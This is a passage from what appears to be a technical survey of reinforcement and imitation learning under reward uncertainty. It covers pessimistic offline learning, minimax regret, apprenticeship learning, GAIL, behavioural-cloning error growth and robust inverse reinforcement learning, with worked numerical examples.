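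There are two main ways to apply pessimism over many steps. Pessimistic value iteration subtracts a margin at every state and action while planning backwards, so sparse data at a late step also lowers the estimated value of the steps that lead there. The resulting policy's loss relative to another policy is at most twice the discounted sum of the margins along that other policy's path. With a margin of 0.05 at every step and γ = 0.9, this bound is 1, compared with a maximum possible return of 10.

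The other way, which is closer to the consistent sets used for unknown rewards, is to keep every value function that fits the data to within a threshold and score each policy by the lowest value that any of them gives it. Jiang and Xie describe an algorithm that starts with a random policy, finds the least favourable candidate for it, raises the probability of actions that do well under that candidate, and repeats. They show that its guarantee also holds for a set of candidates fixed in advance if only the reward is uncertain, but not if the dynamics are uncertain too. In the two-route example, reward 2 is the least favourable for every mixture of routes, so the learner moves steadily towards the bottom route, which is the maximin choice.

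### Guaranteed return and regret can disagree

Suppose B still averages 0.85 after 20 trials. Its true mean then lies between 0.546 and 1, and A's lies between 0.686 and 0.714. The lower-confidence-bound rule still chooses A, because 0.686 is the highest return it can guarantee. Minimax regret instead chooses B, because the regret from choosing A could reach 0.31 if B's true mean is 1, while the regret from choosing B is at most 0.17.

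With an average of 0.85, a learner using minimax regret switches to B after 10 trials and one using guaranteed return switches after 69, so they choose differently in between. A learner that can randomise can limit its regret further. After 20 trials, it chooses B about 65 per cent of the time, which limits its regret to 0.11.

In *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits*, Petrik, Tennenholtz and Ghavamzadeh (2023) argue that lower confidence bounds are unsuitable for minimising regret, because an uncertain option may also be very good. Suppose one option is worth exactly 0 and the learner's beliefs about another are normal with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1. A rule that subtracts one standard deviation from the mean scores the second option at −0.5, so it takes the first. The regret from that choice has a 5 per cent chance of exceeding 2.1, while the same threshold for the uncertain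 option is 1.1. They propose a method that minimises bounds on regret directly and can randomise, and it did better than a lower-confidence-bound method in their simulations.

### Optimistic rules can be minimax optimal too

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, weakened the theoretical case for pessimism. They studied bandit rules that pick the option with the highest value of

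average + α / √n

where n is the number of trials of that option. A negative α makes the rule pessimistic, a positive one makes it optimistic, and zero makes it neutral. They proved that every rule in the range from lower to upper confidence bounds is minimax optimal up to a logarithmic factor. In other words, its largest expected regret over all possible problems is close to the smallest that any rule can achieve.

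The largest regret depends on the least-tested option. Four trials cannot show whether B is much better than A or much worse. A pessimist does badly if B is much better, and an optimist does badly by a similar amount if B is much worse.

No rule is best on every problem either. For any rule, there are problems on which another minimax-optimal rule has far smaller regret, and the ratio of their regrets can grow without bound as the data grow. Pessimism works well if the data contain many trials of some good option, while optimism works well if they contain many trials of every bad option, since any option left is then good. The condition for pessimism is easier to meet. Suppose someone picks five of ten options at random, tests them heavily and tries the others once each. Xiao and colleagues' bound on regret is then lower for the pessimistic rule than for the optimistic one with at least 99.6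 per cent probability. With one heavily tested option out of two, the figure is only 50 per cent. Their simulations showed the same pattern.

Xiao and colleagues also found a criterion that does favour pessimism. It divides the regret on each problem by how hard it is to estimate the best option's value when one already knows which option is best. The pessimistic rule keeps this ratio low on every problem, apart from a slowly growing logarithmic factor, while the neutral and optimistic rules can do arbitrarily worse. The criterion penalises a learner heavily for choosing B when A is best, because A's value is easy to estimate, but only lightly for missing B when B is best.

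This seems a sensible standard when the data come from competent people, who will often have taken good actions. Someone who minds a missed opportunity as much as a bad choice has no reason to adopt it. However, Jiang and Xie recommend judging an algorithm by the measure it is designed to optimise. A lower-confidence-bound rule maximises guaranteed return, so a user who needs a guaranteed minimum need not mind that it has no special advantage in regret.

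Pessimism may also be unnecessary if something else keeps the learner close to its data. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves that neutral estimates match earlier bounds for optimism and pessimism when the learner is penalised for departing from a reference policy. The penalty keeps the ratio between the best policy's probabilities and the reference policy's below a fixed limit, although the limit can be very large when the penalty is weak.

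The answer also changes if the learner keeps learning after deployment. Suppose it has 10,000 choices left and sees the reward each time. Trying B 100 times loses at most about 54 in total, and could gain about 3,000 if B is worth 1. Exploring doesn't help if only one choice is left or if nobody reports the true reward. Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari (2025), in *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning*, designed an algorithm that moves from pessimism towards optimism as it makes more choices, and proved that at any point it does nearly as well as the better of the two. In experiments with simulated robots, *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the better balance depended on the later task.

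### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

Pessimism about unfamiliar situations can protect a learner even from a completely wrong reward. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the rewards in standard datasets with zeros, random numbers, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. They then used five algorithms to train about 16,000 policies on tasks such as making a simulated one-legged robot hop forward without falling. Policies trained on the wrong rewards often did much better than the behaviour in the data, and sometimes better than policies trained on the true reward.

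The explanation has two parts. First, a pessimistic learner gives a low value to anything that leads outside the data. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately maximises the reward it was given, subject to staying within the data over the long term. They call this tendency to stay within the data the "survival instinct".

Second, the data favour good behaviour. Recording stopped whenever the robot fell, and when training on wrong rewards, the researchers also removed the transitions that ended an episode. A policy can therefore stay within the data for a long time only by keeping the robot upright. Simple imitation can still lead to a fall, because it copies each action without looking ahead.

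For a learner with an unknown objective, this is robustness that needs no list of candidate rewards. If every policy that stays within the data is good under the true reward, the learner will do well with almost any label. However, it fails in several situations:

- **The data are diverse.** Some datasets mixed good and poor behaviour, so there were many ways to stay within them. Policies trained on the wrong rewards then generally did worse than those trained on the true one.
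- **Bad episodes last as long as good ones.** In a running task where every episode had 1,000 steps, the learner mostly did no better than imitation.
- **The data favour the wrong behaviour.** Even the correct reward may then fail to produce what the user wants. Li and colleagues warn that changing the rewards will not easily remove a social bias in the data.

The first of these conflicts with the usual advice to collect the most varied data possible. Varied data help a learner find a better policy if its reward is right, but also give it more ways to choose a bad one if the reward is wrong.

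To measure how much a dataset helps, Li and colleagues train on all three wrong rewards and take the lowest true return, J_min. With J* as the estimated best return, their score is J* / (J* − J_min). If J* is 100, a J_min of 80 gives a score of 5 and a J_min of 20 gives 1.25. When the score is high, good results are weak evidence that the reward was right. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the same three wrong rewards to check that its datasets are suitable for testing reward learning.

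### Choosing the width

The width is how far below its estimate a learner values each option, or how large a set of rewards the learner guards against. A designer can choose the width in three steps.

1. **Start from the estimation error.** The margin should hold for everything the learner compares, not just for one option. With 100 observations of each of 50 state-action pairs, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.19 at 95 per cent confidence, compared with 0.14 for a single pair. A pair with no data gets the full range of possible rewards. If the reward comes from demonstrations or comparisons, the designer has to add an allowance for ambiguity that more data would not remove, much as a user of a proxy has to assume how well it correlates with the true reward.
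2. **Vary the width.** The designer trains policies at several widths, from zero upwards, and records each policy's average and worst-case value over the same set of candidate rewards, as Brown and colleagues did by varying λ.
3. **Audit the policies.** People, or some other trusted and expensive check, score a sample of what each policy actually does. Estimating an average score to within 0.1 at 95 per cent confidence takes 185 independent samples if scores lie between 0 and 1.

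The second step shows whether the width affects the choice. With four trials of B, the rule based on Hoeffding's inequality chooses A at every confidence level. With 40 trials and the same average, it chooses B at confidence levels below about 74 per cent and A at higher levels. Only the second case requires the designer to decide how much average performance to give up for a better guarantee.

Widths from theory are often larger than necessary. Petrik and colleagues describe a method that, with ten features and 95 per cent confidence, subtracts about 12 standard deviations from each estimate, although 1.6 would be enough for a single option with normally distributed uncertainty. Jiang and Xie explain that common ways of estimating a neural network's uncertainty break the theoretical guarantees, so the width used with neural networks is usually a rule of thumb. The calculated width is therefore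 best treated as a starting point for the audit.

Pessimism may be too strong if the learner does not act or if its policy nearly copies the one that generated the data. Wan and colleagues point out that assuming the worst outcome wherever data are missing favours policies close to the data-generating one. A designer can check how often the learned policy and the data-generating policy choose the same action, and can also retrain with wrong rewards. If the behaviour hardly changes, the reward has little influence on the policy. Copying is fine if the data come from an expert, but if a smaller width improves the audited score, the original width was too large.

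The main sign of too little pessimism is a high estimated reward with a low audited one, especially if the gap grows as the width shrinks. The designer should then widen the margins or collect data on the actions the policy favours. If the gap remains at large widths, the candidate rewards probably all leave out something the auditors care about.

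## Imitating an expert in the expert's own environment

Pessimism costs nothing if the expert is exactly optimal, the learner can copy the expert perfectly and the environment stays the same. The proof is short. Let E be the expert's policy, and suppose the learner has seen what the expert does in every situation the expert meets. A reward r is in the consistent set only if E is optimal under it. So for every policy π and every consistent r,

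J_π(r) ≤ J*(r) = J_E(r)

Copying the expert therefore has zero regret under every consistent reward, and no policy can have less. Since no policy has a higher value than the expert's under any consistent reward, none has a higher guaranteed value or a higher weighted average value, whatever the weights. So copying is optimal by minimax regret, maximin and average value, and shifting or rescaling the rewards does not change that.

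Other policies may tie with the expert under some of these criteria. If the consistent set includes a reward of zero everywhere and no negative rewards, every policy has a lowest value of zero, so maximin gives no reason to copy the expert, though minimax regret usually does. A reward of 1 for every state-action pair that the expert uses and 0 for all others is consistent, because the expert earns the maximum at every step. Any policy that departs from what the expert does has some regret under this reward. If the expert never randomises, copying is the only policy with zero worst-case regret.

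Each of the following breaks the proof:

- The expert is not optimal. If the expert is within ε of optimal, copying has a regret of at most ε under every consistent reward, but another policy may do better, as in the two-route example.
- The demonstrations are limited, so the learner has to guess what the expert would do in some situations.
- The learner cannot do what the expert does. For example, a driverless car may be unable to recognise the hand gestures that a human driver responds to.
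- The environment is new, so the expert's policy may no longer be optimal. Viano, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, bound how much a learner can lose as its dynamics move away from the expert's.

### Apprenticeship learning as a game

Apprenticeship learning, which aims to do at least as well as the expert under every candidate reward, does not assume that the expert is optimal. Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng proposed it in 2004 for rewards that are weighted sums of k known features. Write w for the weights, μ for the learner's feature expectations and μ_E for the expert's. The learner chooses a policy, an imagined opponent chooses the weights, and the learner seeks

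max over policies of ( min over w of ( w · μ − w · μ_E ) )

This is the worst-case advantage with the expert as the reference policy. However, the opponent can choose any weights within the bounds, including weights under which the expert behaves badly. The demonstrations supply the benchmark μ_E and do not rule out any rewards. (Huang and colleagues solve a different maximin problem, in which the demonstrations do rule out rewards.)

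Suppose the weights can point in any direction and have length at most one. The worst weights then point from the learner's feature expectations μ towards the expert's, μ_E, and the learner's value falls short of the expert's by the distance between μ and μ_E. The learner therefore does best in the worst case by matching the expert's feature expectations, as Abbeel and Ng's algorithm does. If it matches them to within ε, its value is within ε of the expert's under every allowed reward.

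Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, point out that this guarantee keeps the apprentice's performance close to the expert's even when the expert performs badly.

### The multiplicative-weights algorithm

Syed and Schapire change the game by requiring the weights to be non-negative and sum to one. The designer therefore has to say in advance whether more of each feature is good or bad. The opponent does best by putting all the weight on the feature where the learner falls furthest behind the expert or, if the learner is ahead on every feature, where its lead is smallest.

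A linear program could solve this game in principle, but it would need a variable for every policy that doesn't randomise, and there are far too many. The algorithm instead adjusts the weights gradually:

1. Estimate μ_E by averaging the features over the demonstrations, and give every feature the same weight.
2. Find the best policy for the current weights by ordinary planning.
3. Calculate that policy's feature expectations.
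4. Reduce every weight, with larger reductions for features on which the policy does well compared with the expert. Then rescale the weights so that they sum to one.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for T rounds. The final policy picks one of the T policies at random at the start and follows it throughout.

In step 4, the algorithm multiplies each weight by β raised to the power g, where

β = 1 / (1 + √(2 ln k / T)) and g = ( (1 − γ) · (policy's total − expert's total) + 2 ) / 4

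Suppose there are two features, speed and safety, and 100 rounds, so that β is about 0.89. If the first policy scores 0.4 per step above the expert on speed and 0.4 below on safety, g is 0.6 for speed and 0.4 for safety. The weights move from 50 per cent each to 49.4 per cent for speed and 50.6 per cent for safety, so safety counts slightly more in choosing the next policy.

With high probability, the final policy's value under the true reward is at least

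expert's value + v* − ε

where v* is the value of the game, meaning the advantage that the best policy can guarantee. It is never negative. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, v* stays the same if the opponent has to choose the weights first. The learner can then take the best policy for those weights, which is at least as good as the expert's.

The required numbers of rounds and demonstrations grow only with the logarithm of the number of features. With γ = 0.9 and features between −1 and 1, values lie between −10 and 10. To get within ε = 3 at 95 per cent confidence, ignoring smaller sources of error, the bounds require about 1,040 rounds and 1,200 demonstrations for 10 features, and about 3,110 rounds and 2,120 demonstrations for 1,000 features. If no weighting of the features reproduces the true reward exactly, the mismatch adds to ε.

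### Doing better than the expert

The value of the game is positive when some policy collects more of every feature than the expert does. That policy beats the expert under every allowed reward, so the learner can improve on the expert without knowing the weights.

Syed and Schapire tested this in a simple driving simulator, with features defined so that speed was good and collisions and leaving the road were bad. One expert drove fast and ignored collisions. Another drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road.

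| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road events per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Feature matching, fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Multiplicative weights, fast expert | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Feature matching, bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Multiplicative weights, bad expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| Multiplicative weights, no expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |

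The last row shows the result of setting μ_E to zero, which turns the game into plain maximin. That learner never crashed, whereas the one that watched the fast expert crashed every two seconds. The second learner maximises its worst-case advantage over the expert, so it has to keep driving fast, because slowing down would leave it behind the expert if only speed mattered. A learner may therefore do better with no expert than with a reckless one, if the designer is sure about the signs.

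A designer who is unsure whether a feature raises or lowers the reward can include both the feature and its negative. Any gain on one is then a loss on the other, so v* falls to zero and the algorithm goes back to imitating the expert. The improvement over the expert therefore comes from what the designer knows about the reward. If the designer is wrong about whether a feature raises or lowers it, the learner can do worse than the expert.

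### Guarding against the least favourable expert

Many policies can have the same feature expectations, so matching them does not determine how the learner should act. Suppose three roads to a town have 0, 1 and 2 toll gates, and the learner knows only that the expert passes one gate per trip on average. The expert may always take the road with one gate, or may take the other two equally often.

In *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning* (Bashiri, Ziebart and Zhang, 2021), the opponent chooses an expert instead of a reward. The opponent picks the least favourable expert who fits the observed averages, and the learner picks the policy that imitates that expert best. A loss function measures how bad the imitation is. One option is the logarithmic loss, the negative log of the probability that the learner gives to the path the expert takes.

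If the learner always takes the middle road, its loss is infinite against an expert who uses the other two. If it takes each road a third of the time, its loss is log 3, about 1.1, against every expert who fits the average. No policy can guarantee a lower loss, because an expert who chooses evenly among the roads also fits the average, and every policy has a loss of at least log 3 against that expert.

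If the expert had passed half a gate on average, the learner would multiply a road's probability by about 0.43 for each extra gate. In general, the probability of a path is proportional to e^(w · features of the path). This is the policy from maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a widely used method that picks the most random behaviour that matches the expert's features. Bashiri and colleagues prove that it is the special case of their game with logarithmic loss. The exponential form works because it makes the log-probability of a path linear in its features. The average loss therefore depends only on the average features, which are the same for every expert the opponent can choose.

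The entropy-regularised expert described earlier rests on an assumption that people randomise their choices. Here the same policy follows from caution, without that assumption. However, the caution concerns predicting the expert, which is different from earning reward. If the expert always takes the middle road because the other two are dangerous, the learner passes the right number of gates but takes a dangerous road two thirds of the time.

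Bashiri and colleagues also allow other losses, such as the distance between the learner and the expert. For losses that add up over states and actions, they turn the game into a convex problem. On a grid task of size 5,500, their solver took about 15 minutes, and an earlier method took 83. On a simulated highway with noisy demonstrations, Abbeel and Ng's method and a maximum-margin method got worse as the number of examples rose, while the robust method performed very well. The noisy demonstrations came from a maximum-entropy model, though, so the advantage may be smaller with people's actual mistakes.

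### Richer classes of reward

The apprenticeship guarantee covers only the rewards the opponent can choose. If the list of features is short, a learner can match the expert on every one and still behave quite differently. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, found that two methods based on linear rewards did worse than random actions at controlling a simulated four-legged robot.

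If the opponent can choose any reward function, the learner must match the expert's whole occupancy measure to avoid falling behind. This is impractical with few demonstrations, because in a large environment nearly all state-action pairs are missing from the data, and a learner that matched the data exactly could never visit them.

Ho and Ermon's method, known as GAIL, lets the opponent choose almost any reward but penalises rewards that give the expert's recorded behaviour a low score. With their choice of penalty, the opponent becomes a classifier, and training alternates between two players:

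1. Run the current policy and record its state-action pairs.
2. Train the classifier to tell these pairs from the expert's.
3. Change the policy slightly, so that it produces more pairs that the classifier attributes to the expert.

At the solution, the policy minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between its occupancy measure and the expert's. This divergence measures how much two distributions differ, and is zero only if they are identical. The method can also reward entropy, which has a separate use in protecting against errors in a proxy reward.

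Ho and Ermon compared GAIL on nine control tasks with behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation, which trains a policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. They used a scale where random actions score 0 and the expert scores 1. On the harder tasks, GAIL almost always scored at least 0.7, even with the smallest datasets. On the most difficult, a simulated humanoid, it matched the expert, while behavioural cloning never scored above 0.6. Behavioural cloning did better than GAIL on one task, reaching with a robot arm. GAIL needed about as much practice in the environment as the expert had needed to learn the task from the true reward.

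### How errors grow with the length of the task

Behavioural cloning never runs the policy during training, so it does not account for where the policy's mistakes lead. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, warns that a low imitation error does not guarantee success when the robot acts.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, explain the difference between reward matching and behavioural cloning by treating both as games against an opponent. In reward matching, which includes GAIL and apprenticeship learning, the opponent picks a reward and uses it to compare the learner's runs with the expert's. In the game that covers behavioural cloning, the opponent compares the learner's actions with the expert's only in states the expert visited, though it can weight each action by its long-term consequences. If the learner can represent the expert's policy,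 both games have value zero, because copying the expert leaves no difference for the opponent to exploit.

The difference appears when the learner solves its game only approximately, with an average error of ε per step. Over T steps, the worst-case loss grows in proportion to εT for reward matching and εT² for behavioural cloning.

Suppose a task lasts T = 100 steps, and a wrong move at the first step sends the learner over a cliff, where it loses 1 at every step. The learner makes that move with probability 0.1 and copies the expert perfectly everywhere else. Its average error ε over the expert's 100 states is only 0.001, but its expected loss is εT² = 10. If its own runs matched the expert's to within 0.001 per step, its expected loss would be at most about 0.1, so it could fall only about once in a thousand attempts.

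Swamy and colleagues also consider an expert who can say during training what to do in any state the learner reaches. The loss is then proportional to εT times the number of steps the expert needs to recover from a mistake. This helps if the expert can recover quickly, but not if recovery is impossible, as after a fall from a cliff.

Reward matching also has drawbacks. The learner needs a simulator or practice in the real environment, and it has to search over whole sequences of actions. In the earlier task with 20 two-way choices, there are over a million such sequences, compared with only 40 options when matching the expert's action at each step. A small error is also harder to achieve with reward matching. In the cliff example, an ε of 0.001 requires the learner to fall a hundred times less often than the same ε does for behavioural cloning.

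The εT² result does not mean that behavioural cloning always needs much more data for longer tasks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, study cloning with the logarithmic loss, which is what most practitioners use. They assume that the learner chooses from a finite list of policies that includes the expert's, and that the expert never randomises. With probability 1 − δ, the learner's loss is at most

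8R · ln(2 · number of policies / δ) / n

where R is the largest possible total reward and n is the number of demonstrations. With 1,000 policies, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the loss is at most 8.5 per cent of R, however many steps the task has.

The proof is based on whole runs instead of single steps. Until they first disagree, the learner and the expert take the same actions and reach the same states. The chance that they ever disagree is therefore the same whichever of them is in control, and the learner's loss is at most that chance times R. In the cliff example, a learner that falls one time in ten still loses 10, but the number of demonstrations needed to make falls rare does not depend on how long the task continues afterwards.

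Foster and colleagues confirmed this pattern with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, where the loss as a share of the possible reward did not grow with the length of the task. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the policies, questioning the expert during training does not help in general. The results are weaker if the policy can use a separate rule at every step, because the list of candidates then grows with the length of the task, and so does the bound. They are also weaker if the expert randomises, because the loss then generally shrinks in proportion to 1/√n instead of 1/n.

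Continuous actions, such as steering angles, are another difficulty. A learner almost never matches the expert's action exactly, so it will almost certainly differ from the expert at some point in a run, and the argument about whole runs gives no useful bound. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that in this setting, simple imitation algorithms can make errors that grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when they predict the expert's actions well on the expert's own runs.

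### When the learner cannot copy the expert

The results of Foster and colleagues depend on the learner being able to represent the expert's policy. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, show that when it can't, behavioural cloning may settle on a policy much further from the expert than the best one available, however much data it has. For example, the best available policy might differ from the expert by 0.001 on a standard measure of the difference between two distributions of runs. Over 100 steps, behavioural cloning may settle on a policy that differs by about 0.1, or by even more in some problems.

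Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any method that adds up a separate loss for each step can have an error that grows in proportion to the length of the task. Language models are usually trained with one such method, predicting the next token (a word or part of a word), which is a special case of behavioural cloning. A different method could in principle keep the error within a constant factor of the best available, but it requires a minimax search that is impractical for large models.

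A learner that has to make some mistakes should make the least harmful ones. A learner trained by behavioural cloning cannot identify these, because it never observes the consequences of its mistakes. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) returns to the game between policy and reward. The game's value may now be above zero, meaning that for every policy the learner can choose, the opponent can choose a reward under which that policy does worse than the expert. The learner looks for the policy with the smallest worst-case shortfall.

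They first show that a modest number of demonstrations is enough, using a tournament that compares every pair of policies on the measure that best tells them apart. The tournament is far too slow for neural networks. They also cite a lower bound by Jia and colleagues, which shows that no efficient method works for every problem of this kind, even if the learner can ask how good each action would be for the expert.

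A practical algorithm therefore needs an extra assumption. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues measure how flexible the learner's policies are by comparing two quantities in the states the expert visits. One is the improvement from taking the best possible action in each state, and the other is the largest improvement that any of the learner's policies can make. The gap between them, for the least favourable policy and reward, is the completeness error c. With unlimited demonstrations, their algorithm's loss is at most

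T · c + T² · ε + T · √(ln(number of rewards) / number of rounds)

where ε is now the error in optimising the policy. More computation can shrink the second and third terms, but not the first. If c stays bounded, the loss from being unable to copy the expert grows only in proportion to T. The learner can therefore do nearly as well as the expert without copying every action, provided it has some other way to earn as much.

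The algorithm starts its practice runs from states in the demonstrations to avoid searching through every possible sequence of actions. This can waste effort if the learner cannot reach those states. For example, a humanoid robot might learn to finish a backflip from the halfway point but never manage the first half. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues therefore add starting states from other data, such as imperfect attempts by a similar robot. They prove that this helps when the data cover the states visited by the best policy the learner can carry out. Their experiments on control and locomotion tasks support this finding.

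### What a larger class of rewards costs

A larger class of rewards protects the learner against more possible objectives, but it also requires more demonstrations. Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, analyse a learner that practises in the environment and builds a model of its dynamics. To come within ε of the expert, it needs a number of demonstrations roughly proportional to

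(variance of the expert's total reward) · ln(number of rewards) / ε²

Going from 100 candidate rewards to 10,000 therefore doubles the number of demonstrations needed. For behavioural cloning with an expert who randomises, the corresponding bound replaces the number of rewards with the number of policies. Practice in the environment is thus most useful when the possible rewards are simpler to describe than the possible policies. Consistent results from the expert also help, since halving their standard deviation cuts the number of demonstrations needed by three quarters.

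The ε² in this formula means that reducing the error tenfold takes a hundred times as much data. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, reduce this to ten times as much for both demonstrations and practice runs, even if the expert randomises. Their method penalises the opponent for large rewards and the learner for departing from a reference policy. These penalties make the game's objective curved, so its solution is easier to estimate.

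However, the faster rate applies to an objective that includes penalties of fixed strength. A policy can be nearly optimal for that objective and still earn less than the expert under the true reward, for instance because the reference policy is poor. Weaker penalties bring the objective closer to plain imitation, but Zhou and colleagues prove the faster rate only for penalties that stay above zero.

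## Acting in an environment the expert never faced

Copying the expert is the safe choice only while the environment stays the same. Once it changes, rewards that fit the same demonstrations can imply different best actions, as they did for the neighbour's route after the fence came down.

The same can happen when a familiar action has a new effect. Suppose a machine has two buttons, and an expert always presses the right-hand one, which opens the door to a charging room. The reward might come from pressing that button or from being in the room, and a learner can't tell which by watching the expert. If an engineer swaps the buttons' wiring, a learner that values pressing the right-hand button will still press it, while one that values being in the room will press the left-hand button.

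The same ambiguity arises whenever one can shift credit between a state and the states that follow it. Such a shift adds V(s) − γ · (expected V of the next state) to the reward. Over a whole run, these additions cancel except for V at the start, so every policy gains the same amount and the best policy stays the same. But the expected V of the next state depends on the dynamics, so if the dynamics change and the reward does not, the additions no longer cancel and a different policy may become best.

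A new environment can also contain things the old one lacked. If the expert never encountered a type of terrain, the demonstrations provide no evidence about that terrain's reward, so the consistent set includes every value the designer's bounds allow.

### A path across unknown terrain

Suppose a robot has to reach a goal and each step reduces its reward by 0.1. The direct path takes 10 steps and crosses two cells of a terrain that the demonstrations never included. Each of those cells adds w to the reward, where w is between −1 and 1. A detour over familiar ground takes 16 steps. Without discounting, the total reward is −1 + 2w for the direct path and −1.6 for the detour, so the direct path is better if w is above −0.3.

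A maximin robot compares −3.0 with −1.6 and takes the detour. It would still take a 29-step detour, and would then lose 1.9 if the terrain turned out to be harmless.

Minimax regret also takes into account that the terrain might be good. The detour's regret reaches 2.6 if w is 1, while the direct path's regret is at most 1.4. A robot that must choose one path therefore takes the direct one. A robot that can randomise takes the direct path with probability 0.65, which keeps its expected regret at or below 0.91.

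If the designer knows that w cannot be positive, the regret of the detour is at most 0.6 and the robot becomes more cautious:

| Rule | w between −1 and 1 | w between −1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Detour | Detour |
| Minimax regret, one path only | Direct | Detour |
| Minimax regret, randomising | Direct 65% of the time | Direct 30% of the time |
| Average, every w equally likely | Direct | Detour |

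The last row depends on the probabilities. If w is −1 with probability p and otherwise 0, the direct path averages −1 − 2p, so an averaging robot takes the detour once p exceeds 0.3. The demonstrations don't help it estimate p.

### Finding the maximin policy

Huang and colleagues designed their maximin method for new environments. It requires only that the old and new environments share the same features and reward weights. The learner solves

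max over μ of ( min over w of w · μ )

where μ can be any feature expectations that a policy achieves in the new environment, and w can be any weights consistent with the demonstrations in the old one. Equivalently, the learner maximises a guarantee z, subject to z ≤ w · μ for every consistent w. This is a linear program, but it has far too many constraints to write down.

The ellipsoid method can solve such a program without a list of its constraints. It starts with an ellipsoid that contains the solution and tests the point at the centre. If the point violates a constraint, the method uses that constraint to cut away part of the ellipsoid, encloses the rest in a smaller one and repeats. To test a proposed μ and z, the learner does the following:

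1. Check that some policy achieves μ. If there are weights under which μ would score higher than the best policy for those weights, no policy achieves it. Ordinary planning finds the best policy for any weights.
2. Find the consistent weights that give μ its lowest value. This also relies on planning, because the learner has to check which weights fit the expert.
3. If that lowest value is at least z, accept the point. Otherwise, use the constraint for those weights to make the next cut.

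The result is a list of feature expectations, and the learner still needs a policy that achieves them. It gets one by mixing policies that the planner found during the first step. Computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, but the method is slow in practice because each test reruns the ellipsoid method.

Huang and colleagues therefore propose a faster algorithm, based on a method called follow the perturbed leader. It treats the problem as a repeated game between the learner and an adversary. In each round:

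1. The learner adds up all the weights that the adversary has chosen so far, adds some random noise, and plans the best policy for the result.
2. The adversary adds up the feature expectations of the learner's past policies, adds noise, and chooses the consistent weights that make the total value lowest.

After T rounds, the learner picks one of its T policies at random and follows it. Syed and Schapire's multiplicative-weights algorithm would be impractical here because it keeps a weight for each of the adversary's basic options. Those options are the corners of the consistent set, which can have exponentially many.

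With probability at least 1 − 2ξ, the final policy's guaranteed value falls short of the best possible by no more than

k² · (6 + 4√(ln(1/ξ))) / √T

where k is the number of features. With five features and 95 per cent confidence, this is about 342/√T. If the features are scaled so that values lie between −5 and 5, coming within 0.5 of the best guarantee would take about 470,000 rounds. The algorithm was much faster in practice. On a 50 by 50 grid with 25 features, it seemed to converge after 325 rounds, which took a desktop computer 55 minutes.

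### What the cautious learner did

Huang and colleagues first tested the method on grids with several kinds of terrain. The expert crossed a 10 by 10 grid with four kinds of terrain, each with a small penalty, to reach a goal worth 10. The learner had to cross a 50 by 50 grid where a new kind of terrain covered 20% of the cells. They compared the method with a learner that had the correct rewards for the four familiar terrains and a random penalty for the new one.

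The maximin learner avoided the unfamiliar fifth terrain completely and otherwise favoured the same terrains as the expert, whereas the other learner sometimes walked through the fifth terrain. When every move had a 10 per cent chance of going in a random direction, the maximin learner also kept away from the edges of that terrain, though it still occasionally entered it.

These results show that the method avoids unknown terrain, but not that doing so earns more reward. The researchers also used only maps on which planning led to the goal under every consistent reward, which excluded cases where caution might stop the learner from setting out.

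The second test used cart-pole, a standard task in which a cart moves along a track to keep a pole upright. The reward was 1 for each step that the pole stayed up. Huang and colleagues added a blue zone left of centre and a yellow zone further to the right, and did not tell the learner the reward for either. One expert had practised with only the blue zone, which carried a penalty of 2 per step, and kept to the right. Another had practised with only the yellow zone, which gave a reward of 2 per step.

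A learner given only the first expert's behaviour stayed in a narrow strip between the two zones. Given both experts' behaviour, it went further right, into the yellow zone. The second expert had shown that the yellow zone was not harmful, which ruled out the reward functions that had made the learner too cautious to enter the most rewarding part of the track.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

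A proxy reward can fail in a new environment for the same reason, because its designer had particular situations in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* uses a probability model of how designers choose proxies. Let φ be the feature expectations of a robot that optimises a given proxy in the training environment. If the true weights are w, the model assumes that the designer chooses that proxy with probability proportional to

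e^(β · w · φ)

where a higher β means a more skilled designer. Bayes' rule then makes the probability of w proportional to

(prior probability of w) · e^(β · w · φ) / Z(w)

where Z(w) adds up the same exponential over every proxy the designer could have written. If the training environment contains no lava, φ has a zero for lava whatever the proxy, so the proxy provides no evidence about the weight on lava.

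Z(w) is hard to compute because each possible proxy requires solving a planning problem. One shortcut is to sample proxies at random. Another is to have the robot optimise the proxy in the training environment, treat the result as β expert demonstrations, and apply maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning.

The paper tests this approach in a grid world called Lavaland, where a robot should reach a target quickly while avoiding grass and lava. The training maps are 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and lava covers 5 per cent of the test maps. The robot samples rewards from the distribution above and plans for the worst of them. The measure of failure is how often it touches lava. There are four versions of the task:

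- The robot has a separate feature for lava, which the designer never considered.
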